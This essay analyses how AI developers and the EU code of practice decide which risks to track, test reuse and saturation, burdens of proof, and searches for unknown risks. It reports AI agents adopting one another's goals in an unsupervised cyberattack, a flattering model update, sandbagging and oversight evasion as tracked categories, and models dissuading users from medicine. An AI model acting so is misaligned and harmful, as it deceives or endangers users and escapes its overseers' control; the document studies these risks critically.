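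The code can also cover some unlisted risks that OpenAI's rules would exclude, because those rules require a tracked risk to be measurable. Under the code, a company that identifies a risk beyond the four can use other criteria if measurable levels aren't suitable, so the lack of a good test is not a reason to leave the risk out.

A company that adds a fifth risk to its list has to write scenarios, gather information, run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, decide what level is acceptable, and monitor the risk after release. It usually has to bring in outside evaluators too. If it decides that the risk isn't systemic, it avoids all of this. A regulator would notice a missing biology test immediately, but would find it much harder to prove that a company should have added another risk to its list.

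We can compare the two effects using the invented numbers from the earlier worked example. Suppose a careful company has 100 weeks and would spend 55 on testing and 45 on searching, preventing 117 units of harm. If the law makes it spend 70 weeks on testing, the total falls to 115. A careless company that would have spent 20 weeks on testing and none on searching prevents 63 units. The same law raises this to 97, a gain of 34 units, compared with a loss of 2 at the careful company.

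The result changes if managers at the careful company treat the list as complete and stop searching. If the company still tests for 55 weeks but drops its 45 weeks of searching, it loses 24 units, which could undo much of the benefit. Losing a few weeks of searching to the list is a minor problem by comparison.

There isn't enough evidence yet to say which effect is larger. OpenAI might have its four categories because the law has become a ceiling, or because those four risks really are the most important. It was tracking biological, chemical and cyber threats before the code came out. Knowing whether any signatory has told the AI Office about a fifth risk would be more informative. If none has after several years and several surprising incidents, the ceiling would be the better explanation.

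### Why developers run the same tests again

A fixed list of risks also encourages developers to reuse tests, since every new model needs an assessment for the same threats. Saving time is one good reason to do so. Suppose the virology team's 200 questions took 20 weeks to write and check, and take one week to run. Testing a single model would take 21 weeks of work, but reusing the questions on ten models would reduce the average to three weeks per model.

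Repeating a test also makes models easier to compare. If last year's model got 60 questions right and this year's gets 95, the new model is better at answering those questions. If the team had written new questions for this year's model, the higher score might be due to easier questions.

The EU code allows some reuse. Companies needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and they can skip several duties, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one for a given risk. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

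- After identifying the model's risks, the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, including in their behaviour, that could materially increase the risk.

The first condition is a sensible safeguard, because a company that reuses its tests still has to think about what might be new. The other two are weaker. An update can change a model's character without changing its scores, as the flattering update did, and the third condition covers only differences that the company knows about. The older model may also have had little testing. It can be used for comparison if it was already on the market when the code came out, provided the company understands it well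 and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Developers reuse conclusions as well as tests. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models suggests its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Past experience is useful evidence if new models resemble old ones, but searching for new risks is partly a way to check whether they do.

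### How tests wear out

Safety tests, like ordinary benchmarks, can become saturated, meaning that almost every new model does well on them and they stop being useful. The forum post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* describes four biology tests that OpenAI gave to its model o3. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation". On the others, it equalled or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not yet done so. The post criticizes OpenAI for not explaining how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it.

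A saturated test can no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. It may still be worth running on a small or cheap model, where a low score would be informative, but for the most advanced models, another high score adds almost no information.

SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful measure for several reasons at once. The benchmark consists of 500 real programming problems, and automatic tests check each solution. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after trying to remove problems that were impossible to solve, and it became a standard measure of progress. It matters for safety because OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its *Preparedness Framework*. But OpenAI abandoned the benchmark after only 18 months, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

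Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or were flawed. It audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

That comes to at least 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the total. A model that solved all 500 correctly might therefore score only about 84%, so the best models may already have been near the limit. The limit is approximate because a correct solution can sometimes pass a faulty test by luck, and a model can also pass if it has memorised the exact answer the test expects.

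The other problem was memorisation. OpenAI found the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that problems or their solutions had got into models' training data. Public tests are especially prone to this because people copy and discuss the questions online, and they do so more often as a test becomes more popular.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI recommends replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. Switching makes sense, but it ends the series of comparable scores, which was one of the main reasons for keeping the old benchmark.

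These faults can mislead a safety team in different directions. Tests that reject correct answers make a model look less capable, so a developer may wrongly conclude that it is below a danger threshold. Leaked answers make a model look more capable, so a developer testing its knowledge of virology could add safeguards it doesn't need. In a test of behaviour, however, leaked questions can make a model look safer than it is. A model that recognises a standard question about self-harm may give the approved answer, then respond badly when a user describes the same problem in her own words.

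The EU code gives some protection against tests that have become unreliable. Companies must use state-of-the-art evaluations, and they must update their report to the AI Office if new developments seriously undermine their grounds for accepting a risk. The code's examples include developments that undermine the validity of their evaluations. An audit like OpenAI's could therefore force a company to reassess a model it had already released. But the company has to learn about the fault in the test first, and few tests get such an audit.

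Rapid progress also reduces the time saved by reusing tests, because it makes them obsolete sooner. If the virology questions last for only two models, they take 11 weeks per model instead of three.

### Anthropic's advice on better tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) discusses several of these problems. Its recommendations come from the company's own experience, so it is better evidence of what experienced testers worry about than of how common each fault is. Anthropic points out that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

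Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model tends to cause or contribute to harm, which is different from a test of what the model can do. By this definition, the virology questions aren't a safety evaluation, even though a safety framework may rely on them.

One gap Anthropic identifies is that many tests measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would not help someone who needed support or a referral to a person who could help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Scores can also change for trivial reasons, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

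Single-question tests miss harms that develop gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, but together they show that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

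Automatic graders introduce their own errors. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that an AI grader may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from its own developer, and may rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. The company advises checking graders against human experts and using new, varied questions to limit the effects of leaks.

Tests can also be dangerous, especially when staff have turned off a model's safeguards. Ryan reports that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. This was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves fewer chances to see how a model behaves online.

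Most of this advice would improve confirmatory testing. Anthropic's first priority is to define what a test should measure before running it, which a team searching for new risks can't do. The simulated conversations are more useful for that search, because they produce different transcripts every time and some may show something unexpected. But if the grader checks only for help with scams, someone would still have to read the transcripts to notice anything else.

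### When reuse makes room for searching

Reusing a good test saves time that a developer can spend on searching. If reuse made each week of testing twice as productive in the earlier example, the best split of 100 weeks would change from 55 weeks of testing and 45 of searching to 38 of testing and 62 of searching. The company would then prevent 126 units of harm instead of 117.

A company gets less from the saving if it doesn't use the time to search more. If it keeps the same 55 weeks on testing, it averts 123 units. If it cuts testing to 38 weeks and releases the model 17 weeks sooner, it averts 122. All three choices are better than having no reusable test. Deadlines and the preference for measurable work push managers towards keeping the time on testing or releasing sooner, and the EU code's rules on reuse don't require them to spend the saved time looking for new risks.

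Reusing evaluations replaces the search for new risks when managers treat another run of an old test as if it were part of that search. Good results on the same tests for five models in a row are no evidence of safety from unlisted risks, though a chart of them may suggest that evidence of safety is growing.

Rerunning a saturated test is as wasteful as rerunning one on which the model is certain to score far below the threshold, because neither result will affect any decision.

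A developer can also keep part of a test and replace the rest. The virology team could keep 50 of its old questions secret and reuse them to compare models, while replacing the other 150 as they leak or become too easy. Writing the new questions would take the virologists' time but not the nurse's, so she could spend those weeks reading transcripts from tests the company has already run, where nobody looked at anything beyond the grader's score.

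## The burden of proof on a newly proposed risk

Suppose a nurse reading an AI company's old transcripts finds four conversations in which the model talks a user out of taking prescribed medicine. She thinks the company should treat this as a new risk, and her manager tells her to prove it.

The manager's demand combines three questions: who has to produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what the company would do in response. The nurse might want more transcripts read, a proper test, a threshold that triggers safeguards, or a halt to the next release. Four transcripts could be enough to justify a closer look but far too few to justify a halt, just as police need less evidence to search a house than a court needs to convict its owner.

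### Who has to show what

Developers often act on risks already on their lists without proof that a model poses them. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several safety practices after deciding that Astra *may* have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In these cases, the people who want to go ahead have to show that the model is safe enough.

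When a risk isn't on a developer's list, the people worried about it have to produce the evidence, and adding it to the list shifts that burden. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk. Google says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk, but the default is to proceed until it adds one.

Anyone can invent a risk in a minute, and no company could disprove them all, so there is good reason to ask the proposer for some evidence first. But the nurse can't find out how often the model gives this advice unless the company gives her more transcripts and computing time. An outside psychiatrist with the same worry has even less access to either. It seems fair to ask the proposer for an observation and a believable route to harm, and to ask the company to pay for measuring how common the problem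 is.

Sometimes neither the person proposing a risk nor the person doubting it can get the evidence. OpenAI doesn't track nuclear weapons as a full category, partly because nobody can study them properly without classified information. That reason is unrelated to how bad a nuclear attack would be.

It is also hard to tell how much evidence would be enough. A company that hasn't set a limit on the risk it will accept can always ask for another study, and Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining that limit.

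### The five criteria on the first day

The table shows how the nurse's finding would do against OpenAI's five criteria for a tracked category on the day she reports it.

| Criterion | Result on the first day | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably passes, since millions of users depend on medicine | Nothing more needed |
| Measurable | Fails, because nobody has a test for it | Several months of work on a test that uses long conversations |
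| Severe | Unclear, because nobody knows how many users stop treatment | An estimate of how many do, and what happens to them |
| Net new | Doubtful, since websites and friends already talk people out of treatment | A comparison with those sources |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably fails, because the harm builds up slowly and the company can withdraw the model | Perhaps nothing |

Whether the risk meets the severity standard depends on numbers that nobody has. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 10,000 stops taking a drug they need, that is 50,000 people. If one in 20 of them dies, the total is 2,500 deaths, which meets OpenAI's standard of thousands. If only one in 100,000 users stops, the total is 250 deaths, which does not meet it.

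A newly discovered risk will nearly always fail the second criterion, and a company has less reason to build a test for a risk it doesn't track.

The fifth criterion is different because it excludes a kind of harm, so more evidence may not help. This is somewhat reasonable, since waiting for better evidence is less dangerous when a harm develops slowly and the company can reverse it than when the threat is an engineered virus. But waiting is only safe if someone monitors for the harm after release, and withdrawing the model can't undo deaths that have already happened.

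OpenAI's criteria don't reject every new risk. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents adopted one another's goals. A risk based on that behaviour would probably count as plausible and net new, and a large attack could do its damage at once. The risk would fail mainly because there is no good test for it. The criteria therefore favour new risks that resemble attacks over those that resemble bad advice.

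A high bar for creating a tracked category is reasonable because each category commits OpenAI to measuring the capability in every model the framework covers and preparing safeguards. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the 2025 framework can require the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it set the bar for severity high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The five criteria are most harmful when a manager also uses them to decide whether anyone should investigate a possible risk.

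### Cohere's case for waiting

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, asks for strong evidence much earlier. Some developers set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, but Cohere takes a different approach. In its safety framework, it argues that studies of whether these capabilities will arise and cause real harm use immature methods and often lack clear threat models (Cohere, 2025). It also says that research on biological risk mainly covers access to information, leaves out the other steps in an attack, and doesn't systematically compare language models with the internet.

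These were fair criticisms of much of the research at the time. They are good reasons not to set a precise threshold, but also to do better research, and Cohere itself says the field needs better methods. Instead, the company concentrates its own checks on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". When Cohere (2025) announced the framework, it said it was "not focused on speculative risks".

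Cohere rates the likelihood of discriminatory results in hiring as high because "there is a large body of research on this potential harm." The rating may well be right, but the amount of research on a harm depends partly on how long people have known about it. By the same reasoning, a harm discovered last week would look unlikely.

Cohere's rule for releasing models has a similar weakness. The company considers a model acceptable if tests show no significant decline from the models it has already launched. A new model that talked people out of taking medicine would pass if all the earlier models did so too.

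Cohere's customers make its position easier to defend. A bank's private document assistant gives strangers fewer chances to misuse it than a public chatbot does, and Cohere judges likelihood in that setting. Its argument would be much weaker from a company with hundreds of millions of users. The argument about autonomy is less convincing now than it was in February 2025. A developer could still call an unsupervised cyberattack by AI agents speculative then, but OpenAI's agents carried one out 17 months later.

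### How persuasion left the list and came back

Companies also have to decide what evidence they need before they stop tracking a risk. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the best-documented example. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each category had a risk scale from low to critical.

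OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. Its main stated reasons were that the risk didn't fit the framework's new definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would keep studying persuasion and emotional well-being, investigate influence operations, and support laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

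The first reason follows from a definition that OpenAI had just written, because thousands of deaths are hard to trace to propaganda, even propaganda that changes an election. The second reason concerns the remedy. Laws and content labels may well do more about propaganda than a test before release, but having a better remedy doesn't make the risk smaller. OpenAI could also have supported the laws and kept the test.

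*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports outside reactions to the company's decision on persuasion risk. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks just as their models approached them.

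An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously defended OpenAI, saying he thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is difficult to test before release and vaguer than a weapons attack. Goldman and Kahn also mention a study in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A model with a high persuasion score can therefore be useful or dangerous, while it is harder to find a harmless use for detailed help with a nerve agent.

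Testing is difficult, but three months later the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assesses persuasion and manipulation as one of seven areas of risk. This shows only that a laboratory can build a test, whereas OpenAI's criterion also requires the test to closely track the potential for severe harm, which is much harder to achieve.

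In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the threshold to the company's own research on how AI systems manipulate people. Google used much the same evidence as OpenAI but came to a different decision. The EU's code of practice had named harmful manipulation two months earlier, so the law may have influenced Google too.

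OpenAI restored the risk to its documents in May 2026, as harmful manipulation, in the framework it wrote for its legal duties. The framework covers the risk in less detail than OpenAI did in 2023. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no levels for the risk. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but is still working out how to do so for manipulation. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for a harm that depends on thousands of accounts working together, though the harm may have begun by the time monitoring finds it.

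The law now required OpenAI to address the risk whether or not a critic could prove it, but it didn't provide a good way to measure the risk.

OpenAI's removal of the persuasion category looks worse than it was because the company released the flattering update to ChatGPT nine days later. A persuasion test could easily have missed that update, since the category was about changing people's beliefs and the update mostly confirmed beliefs they already had.

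### Four filters

In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) starts from the persuasion case and goes on to compare safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Sudden, quantifiable risks appear throughout. The companies describe risks that are harder to quantify, such as manipulation, fluently where the law requires it, but mostly leave them out of their voluntary frameworks. Maynard calls the gap between the risks companies choose to cover and those regulators require them to cover the "safety differential", and the neglected risks "orphan risks".

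Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks remain in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The nurse's finding would have difficulty passing any of them. Nobody can yet measure it, and the harm to each person is small compared with a pandemic. An auditor could more easily check whether the company ran a virology test than whether it took the risk of bad medical advice seriously. And a company that made its model more cautious about health might lose users to a rival that didn't.

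The evidence for the filters varies. OpenAI states the first two among its criteria, so anyone can check them against the text. Competitive cost is harder to establish as a filter, because a company is unlikely to write that it dropped a risk to keep up with its rivals. Etzioni's remark about revenue is hard to confirm for the same reason. The closest evidence in the documents is a provision in both OpenAI's and Google's frameworks that lets the company take account of weaker safeguards on rival models. That provision affects how strongly a company guards against a listed risk, but doesn't show why it left another risk off the list.

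Other frameworks partly support Maynard's account. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation. Google's framework does have a threshold for manipulation, which shows that the filters Maynard describes don't always keep such a risk out.

Maynard points out that there is little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely in the year before OpenAI put it back in the framework. He adds that while persuasion was out of the framework, OpenAI still had policies for it, but no published thresholds, advance commitments, or public record that outsiders could compare from one version to the next.

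The paper is a preprint. Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote the first version with Maynard's guidance, and he then spent three days rewriting it himself. Anthropic is one of the four companies he compares, which is a further reason to check the paper's claims against the original documents.

### A burden that rises with the cost of acting

The evidence for a risk is strong enough to justify an action if the probability that the risk is real, multiplied by the loss the action would avert, is greater than the action's cost. Suppose a risk would cause a $1 billion loss, and a $200,000 probe would avert $100 million of it. The probe is worthwhile if the probability that the risk is real is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $100 million is $200,000.

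The break-even probability is C/(fL), where C is the cost of the action, L is the loss, and f is the share of the loss that the action would avert. A probe averts nothing by itself, so f depends on what happens afterwards. If the probe has a 50% chance of finding the problem, managers have a 40% chance of acting on the result, and their safeguards would avert half the loss, then f is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

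The table applies the formula to four possible responses to the same $1 billion risk. The costs are invented.

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the risk is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester reads transcripts for two weeks | $10,000 | $10 million | 0.1% |
| A team runs a probe | $200,000 | $100 million | 0.2% |
| The company sets a threshold and builds safeguards | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
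| The company delays a release for three months | $300 million | $900 million | 33% |

A risk with a 1% chance of being real justifies reading and probing, but not safeguards or a delay. The manager who tells the nurse to prove the risk before anyone looks into it is demanding the level of proof needed for safeguards or a delay just to start investigating.

The evidence can build up from one row to the next. Suppose the probe has a 50% chance of detecting a real problem and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the probability from 1% to about 9%, enough for safeguards. If a second, independent probe also comes back positive, the probability rises to about 50%, which is enough for a delay.

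If the first probe finds nothing, the probability drops to about 0.5%, and after a second null result it falls below 0.3%. The company then has good reason to stop probing, at least until someone brings new evidence.

Nobody will know these probabilities accurately, but a rough estimate is enough for responses that take little effort. For those, the manager only has to judge whether the nurse's finding has better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being serious, and four real transcripts should usually be enough for that. For a three-month delay, it matters a great deal whether the probability is 10% or 50%.

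The formula is easy to abuse. If someone claims that a risk would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability for the probe falls to 0.0002%, and almost any scenario would pass. The proposer should therefore have to justify the size of the loss as well as its probability. A fixed limit on spending at each step also helps, because the company could then waste $200,000 on an exaggerated claim, but not $300 million.

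### The two errors

A company can err by dismissing a proposed risk that is real or by acting on one that isn't.

A company will find it easier to learn from false alarms than from missed risks. If it delays a release for a risk that turns out not to exist, everyone can see the delay and someone will eventually ask what it achieved. If it dismisses a real risk, nobody runs the test that would have exposed the mistake. The company may find out only when people get hurt, which for some risks would be too late. Stelling and colleagues argue that older industries learned by trial and error from their accidents, but that harms such as an AI-enabled biological attack leave little chance to do so.

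But false alarms can make even a cheap probe expensive. In the earlier example, the probe has a 5% chance of reporting a problem that doesn't exist, and managers then have a 40% chance of spending $10 million on safeguards. When the risk isn't real, this adds an average of $200,000 to the cost of probing, as much as the probe itself. The break-even probability doubles to about 0.4%. If managers instead responded to a positive result by delaying the release for three months, it would rise to about 5%. A probe is therefore worth running on much weaker evidence if a positive result leads to another test rather than an immediate delay.

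False alarms also use up attention and damage the searchers' credibility. Suppose a large developer probes 500 proposed risks in a year and five of them are real. The probes would raise about 25 false alarms and detect only two or three of the real risks. The probes would cost $100 million and unnecessary safeguards about another $100 million, but finding the real risks is valuable enough that the developer would still have a net gain of nearly $300 million.

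The whole gain disappears if managers get tired of the alarms and their chance of acting on one falls from 40% to 10%. A second probe of each alarm would take little effort and remove nearly all the false ones, but it would also miss half of the real ones. The searchers could avoid some of this loss by using a different method for the second probe, particularly one that is good at confirming a specific suspicion.

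OpenAI's testers may have faced this problem in April 2025, if earlier warnings as vague as theirs had come to nothing. They would have been in a stronger position if the company had agreed beforehand to test for two more days after such a warning. Checking the warning would have meant only a short delay, and nobody would have needed to prove that the update was dangerous.

### Statuses between ignored and tracked

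A company that wants to respond in steps needs a category for risks that deserve attention but not yet a full set of thresholds. OpenAI's Research Categories partly serve this purpose. They cover sandbagging, autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to share summaries of its findings where feasible, and its internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether the evidence justifies a change.

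The status helps with risks that fail to qualify only because nobody can measure them yet, since it commits OpenAI to working on the measurement. Some of the categories also have immediate consequences. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches the High threshold in any tracked category.

Long-range autonomy also shows that Research Category status can achieve little by itself. In April 2025, OpenAI defined this autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing them. That describes well what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face 15 months later. The company had already identified the danger, but what staff saw in May 2026 never reached the leaders handling the incident. OpenAI promises to review each Research Category "periodically" but sets no interval,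 and the framework doesn't say what observation would require an immediate response.

OpenAI also didn't make persuasion a Research Category in 2025, although that status seems suited to a risk that people find hard to measure. A Research Category must still have the potential to contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI had decided that persuasion didn't meet its definition. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was treating persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem and that it might not stay that way as models become more capable. A risk that is mild today but could grow with the models is a natural candidate for research. In its 2026 legal document, OpenAI describes exploratory work on manipulation that is much like a Research Category, though it isn't called one.

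Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels, introduced in April 2026, look similar but mostly serve another purpose. Flynn and colleagues explain that they help the company notice "less extreme risks sooner". For example, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model gives people with modest resources enough help to create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm". This sets a lower threshold for a familiar danger and does not help with new ones.

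The second tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, does lower the burden of proof. It applies once a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then has to assess the remaining risk periodically, but it doesn't have to produce a safety case, the fuller argument with evidence that it requires at its higher, critical levels. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which weaker evidence of danger justifies a less demanding response.

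Google labels uncertainty separately from severity. Its threshold for manipulation is a critical level, meaning that the harm would be severe, but the company marks it "exploratory" because the research is at an early stage. This improves on OpenAI's single status, which covers risks that nobody can measure yet, risks that mainly weaken other safeguards, and a nuclear risk that needs classified research. With Google's framework, readers can tell whether a risk has a lower status because it is smaller or because people know less about it.

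Google also considers a safeguard's drawbacks when deciding how much protection to recommend. For manipulation, it advises against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security even if the drawbacks are substantial. Both judgements are open to challenge, but critics can at least see which considerations Google weighed.

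The nurse's finding still wouldn't qualify for either company's intermediate status on the first day, since both expect some account of how significant or severe harm could come about. She needs an earlier status for it. A company could keep a register of candidate risks and admit any with a real observation and a believable route to harm. Each entry would have a named person responsible for it, a small probe, and a deadline for the company to promote it, drop it or explain why it needs more time. The company should also record in advance what result would lead to each decision.

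The date would assure the nurse that her finding couldn't sit unread for a year, and her manager that a weak idea wouldn't take up staff time indefinitely. A passed date shouldn't be enough to remove a risk that the company already tracks, because outsiders may rely on the tests and commitments it would be giving up. The company should have to publish evidence that the danger is smaller than it thought or that something else now controls it. In explaining why it dropped persuasion in 2025, OpenAI named some other controls but gave no evidence of how well they worked.

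## Discovery teams at AI developers and public institutes

A register of candidate risks stays empty unless someone is assigned to look for them. OpenAI made the clearest attempt to assign that work in December 2023, in the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2023) listed "seeking out unknown-unknowns" second among the framework's five elements, after testing for the tracked categories. It promised to keep running a process to identify, analyse and track categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet recognised.

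The company assigned this work to its new Preparedness team. If the team found a new category of risk, it had to draft a change to the framework and set out the evidence for and against it. The draft would go into a monthly report to company leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group. The group would assess the case and leaders would then decide, but the board could overrule them. Other teams could also propose changes, and a faster process was available for urgent risks.

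OpenAI wrote much less about how it would find new risks. The team would follow outside research and watch for misuse of released models. OpenAI did not require anyone to try out a model without working from a fixed list of harms, and it promised no particular number of staff, hours or computers for the search. It also planned to identify new categories of risk "as they emerge", which could mean waiting for the first signs of harm.

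OpenAI expected its four tracked categories to catch some dangers it hadn't listed. It chose them as a minimal set of tripwires, so that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would require a model to cross at least one. For example, a model that learned to steal money to pay for its own computers would probably have crossed the autonomy threshold first. But because OpenAI chose the categories to fit catastrophes it could imagine, they may not catch one it didn't foresee.

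### A contest for unfamiliar threats

The best-documented search under this element was a contest, the Preparedness Challenge. OpenAI launched it in late 2023 along with the Preparedness team, before publishing the framework, and later counted it as part of its work on unknown unknowns. The contest offered $25,000 in API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models, to each of up to ten entries, for a maximum of $250,000. OpenAI wanted to identify "less obvious areas of concern" and hoped to recruit some of the best entrants.

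OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the possible damage and clarity. The best ones included a proof of concept and showed what an attacker would gain from using AI. OpenAI's announcement names nine of the ten winners and their entries' titles. The table sorts these nine entries by how far they seem to depart from the risks OpenAI was already tracking. The sorting is rough because the titles don't explain how the attacks would work.

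| Relation to OpenAI's list | Winning topics |
|---|---|
| Close to a listed risk or a known attack | Running ransomware attacks at scale; using prompt injection to get dangerous responses from a model |
| Possibly a new path to a listed risk | Causing plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies; tampering with patients' doses of medicine |
| Outside the list | Starting a financial crisis in a strategically important country; impeding people's access to medical care; identifying private information in public settings; reverse-engineering classified information; choosing targets for blackmail and scams |

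More than half the topics were outside the list, which is a good result for what the contest cost. Most of these were unfamiliar only as AI risks, though. Central bankers have long studied how financial crises start, and aviation engineers know that aircraft depend on radio. The entries mostly found unknown knowns, by connecting old dangers to AI. A contest suits this kind of discovery well because the knowledge is already spread among people in many professions.

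OpenAI limited the contest to catastrophic misuse, so all nine topics involve somebody using a model to do harm. Three of the best-known surprises of the next three years would have been hard to enter because they happened without a malicious user: the flattering update, emergent misalignment and the attack on Hugging Face.

About 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive. They wrote about online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. But OpenAI had listed "individualized persuasion" first among the risks in the announcement that launched the contest, so most entrants were developing a risk that the organisers had just named.

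Some entrants may have taken the idea from the announcement, and others may have reached it independently because many people were worried about propaganda. Independent agreement would be modest evidence that the risk mattered, but not that it was new. None of the nine published titles is plainly about persuasion, so the graders seem to have succeeded in rewarding less common ideas. Despite the entrants' concern, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework 16 months after publishing it.

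The Good-Turing estimate could have helped OpenAI decide whether to hold a second contest. If 30 ideas had each appeared only once among 300 entries, the next entry would have had about a 10% chance of containing a new idea. OpenAI's announcement gives the share of the most common theme, but not how many ideas only one person submitted.

The rules also favoured attacks that a current model can already help with, because a proof of concept is easier to produce for these than for harms that need a more capable model or months of conversation. API credits are a poor prize for people who don't program, such as nurses. Cash, and a separate prize for harms without an attacker, would probably have drawn a wider range of entries.

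OpenAI wrote that the contest had revealed new types of risk and would help it improve its testing and safeguards, but its announcement doesn't identify a test that changed as a result. None of the five topics outside the list became a tracked category or a Research Category in the 2025 framework. The ideas may have been weak, or nobody may have developed them far enough to meet the criteria. For example, a financial crisis could easily cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but OpenAI would also have needed a test that measured how much a model helped to start one.

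### How the search disappeared from the framework

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as having "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The new version dropped the duty to seek out unknown unknowns. OpenAI's log of 12 key changes lists the lower priority given to safety drills but not the removal of this duty.

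The company's starting assumption had also changed. In 2023 it thought its list was almost certainly incomplete, but in 2025 it wrote that it believed "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. The two statements are compatible, since a short list can still have gaps, but the second gives staff less reason to look for those gaps.

OpenAI could still add new risks to its tracked categories. It promised to review the categories periodically, or when it learned something significant, and to consider updating the whole framework at least once a year. But it removed one team's explicit duty to look for new categories and make the case for adding them.

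In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI now plans to revise its framework once an unknown risk becomes known, which he says defeats the purpose. He thinks a company should treat unknown unknowns as a threat in their own right, before it can identify any of them. When he assessed GPT-4 Turbo under the earlier framework, he rated its risk from unknown unknowns at about 2.2 on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), slightly higher than his rating for any of the four named categories.

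No test supports the figure of 2.2, and another critic might just as reasonably have chosen 1.2 or 3. But a company that gives no number is in practice treating the risk as zero, so even a rough number could be useful if it led the company to leave a margin of safety, as Collman and colleagues recommend.

But Mowshowitz is too generous to the 2023 version. OpenAI never set thresholds for unknown unknowns, and a newly discovered category would have received thresholds only after the company had described it and approved the change. Under both versions, therefore, OpenAI would test for a risk only after somebody had identified it, though in 2023 a team was responsible for trying to identify risks sooner.

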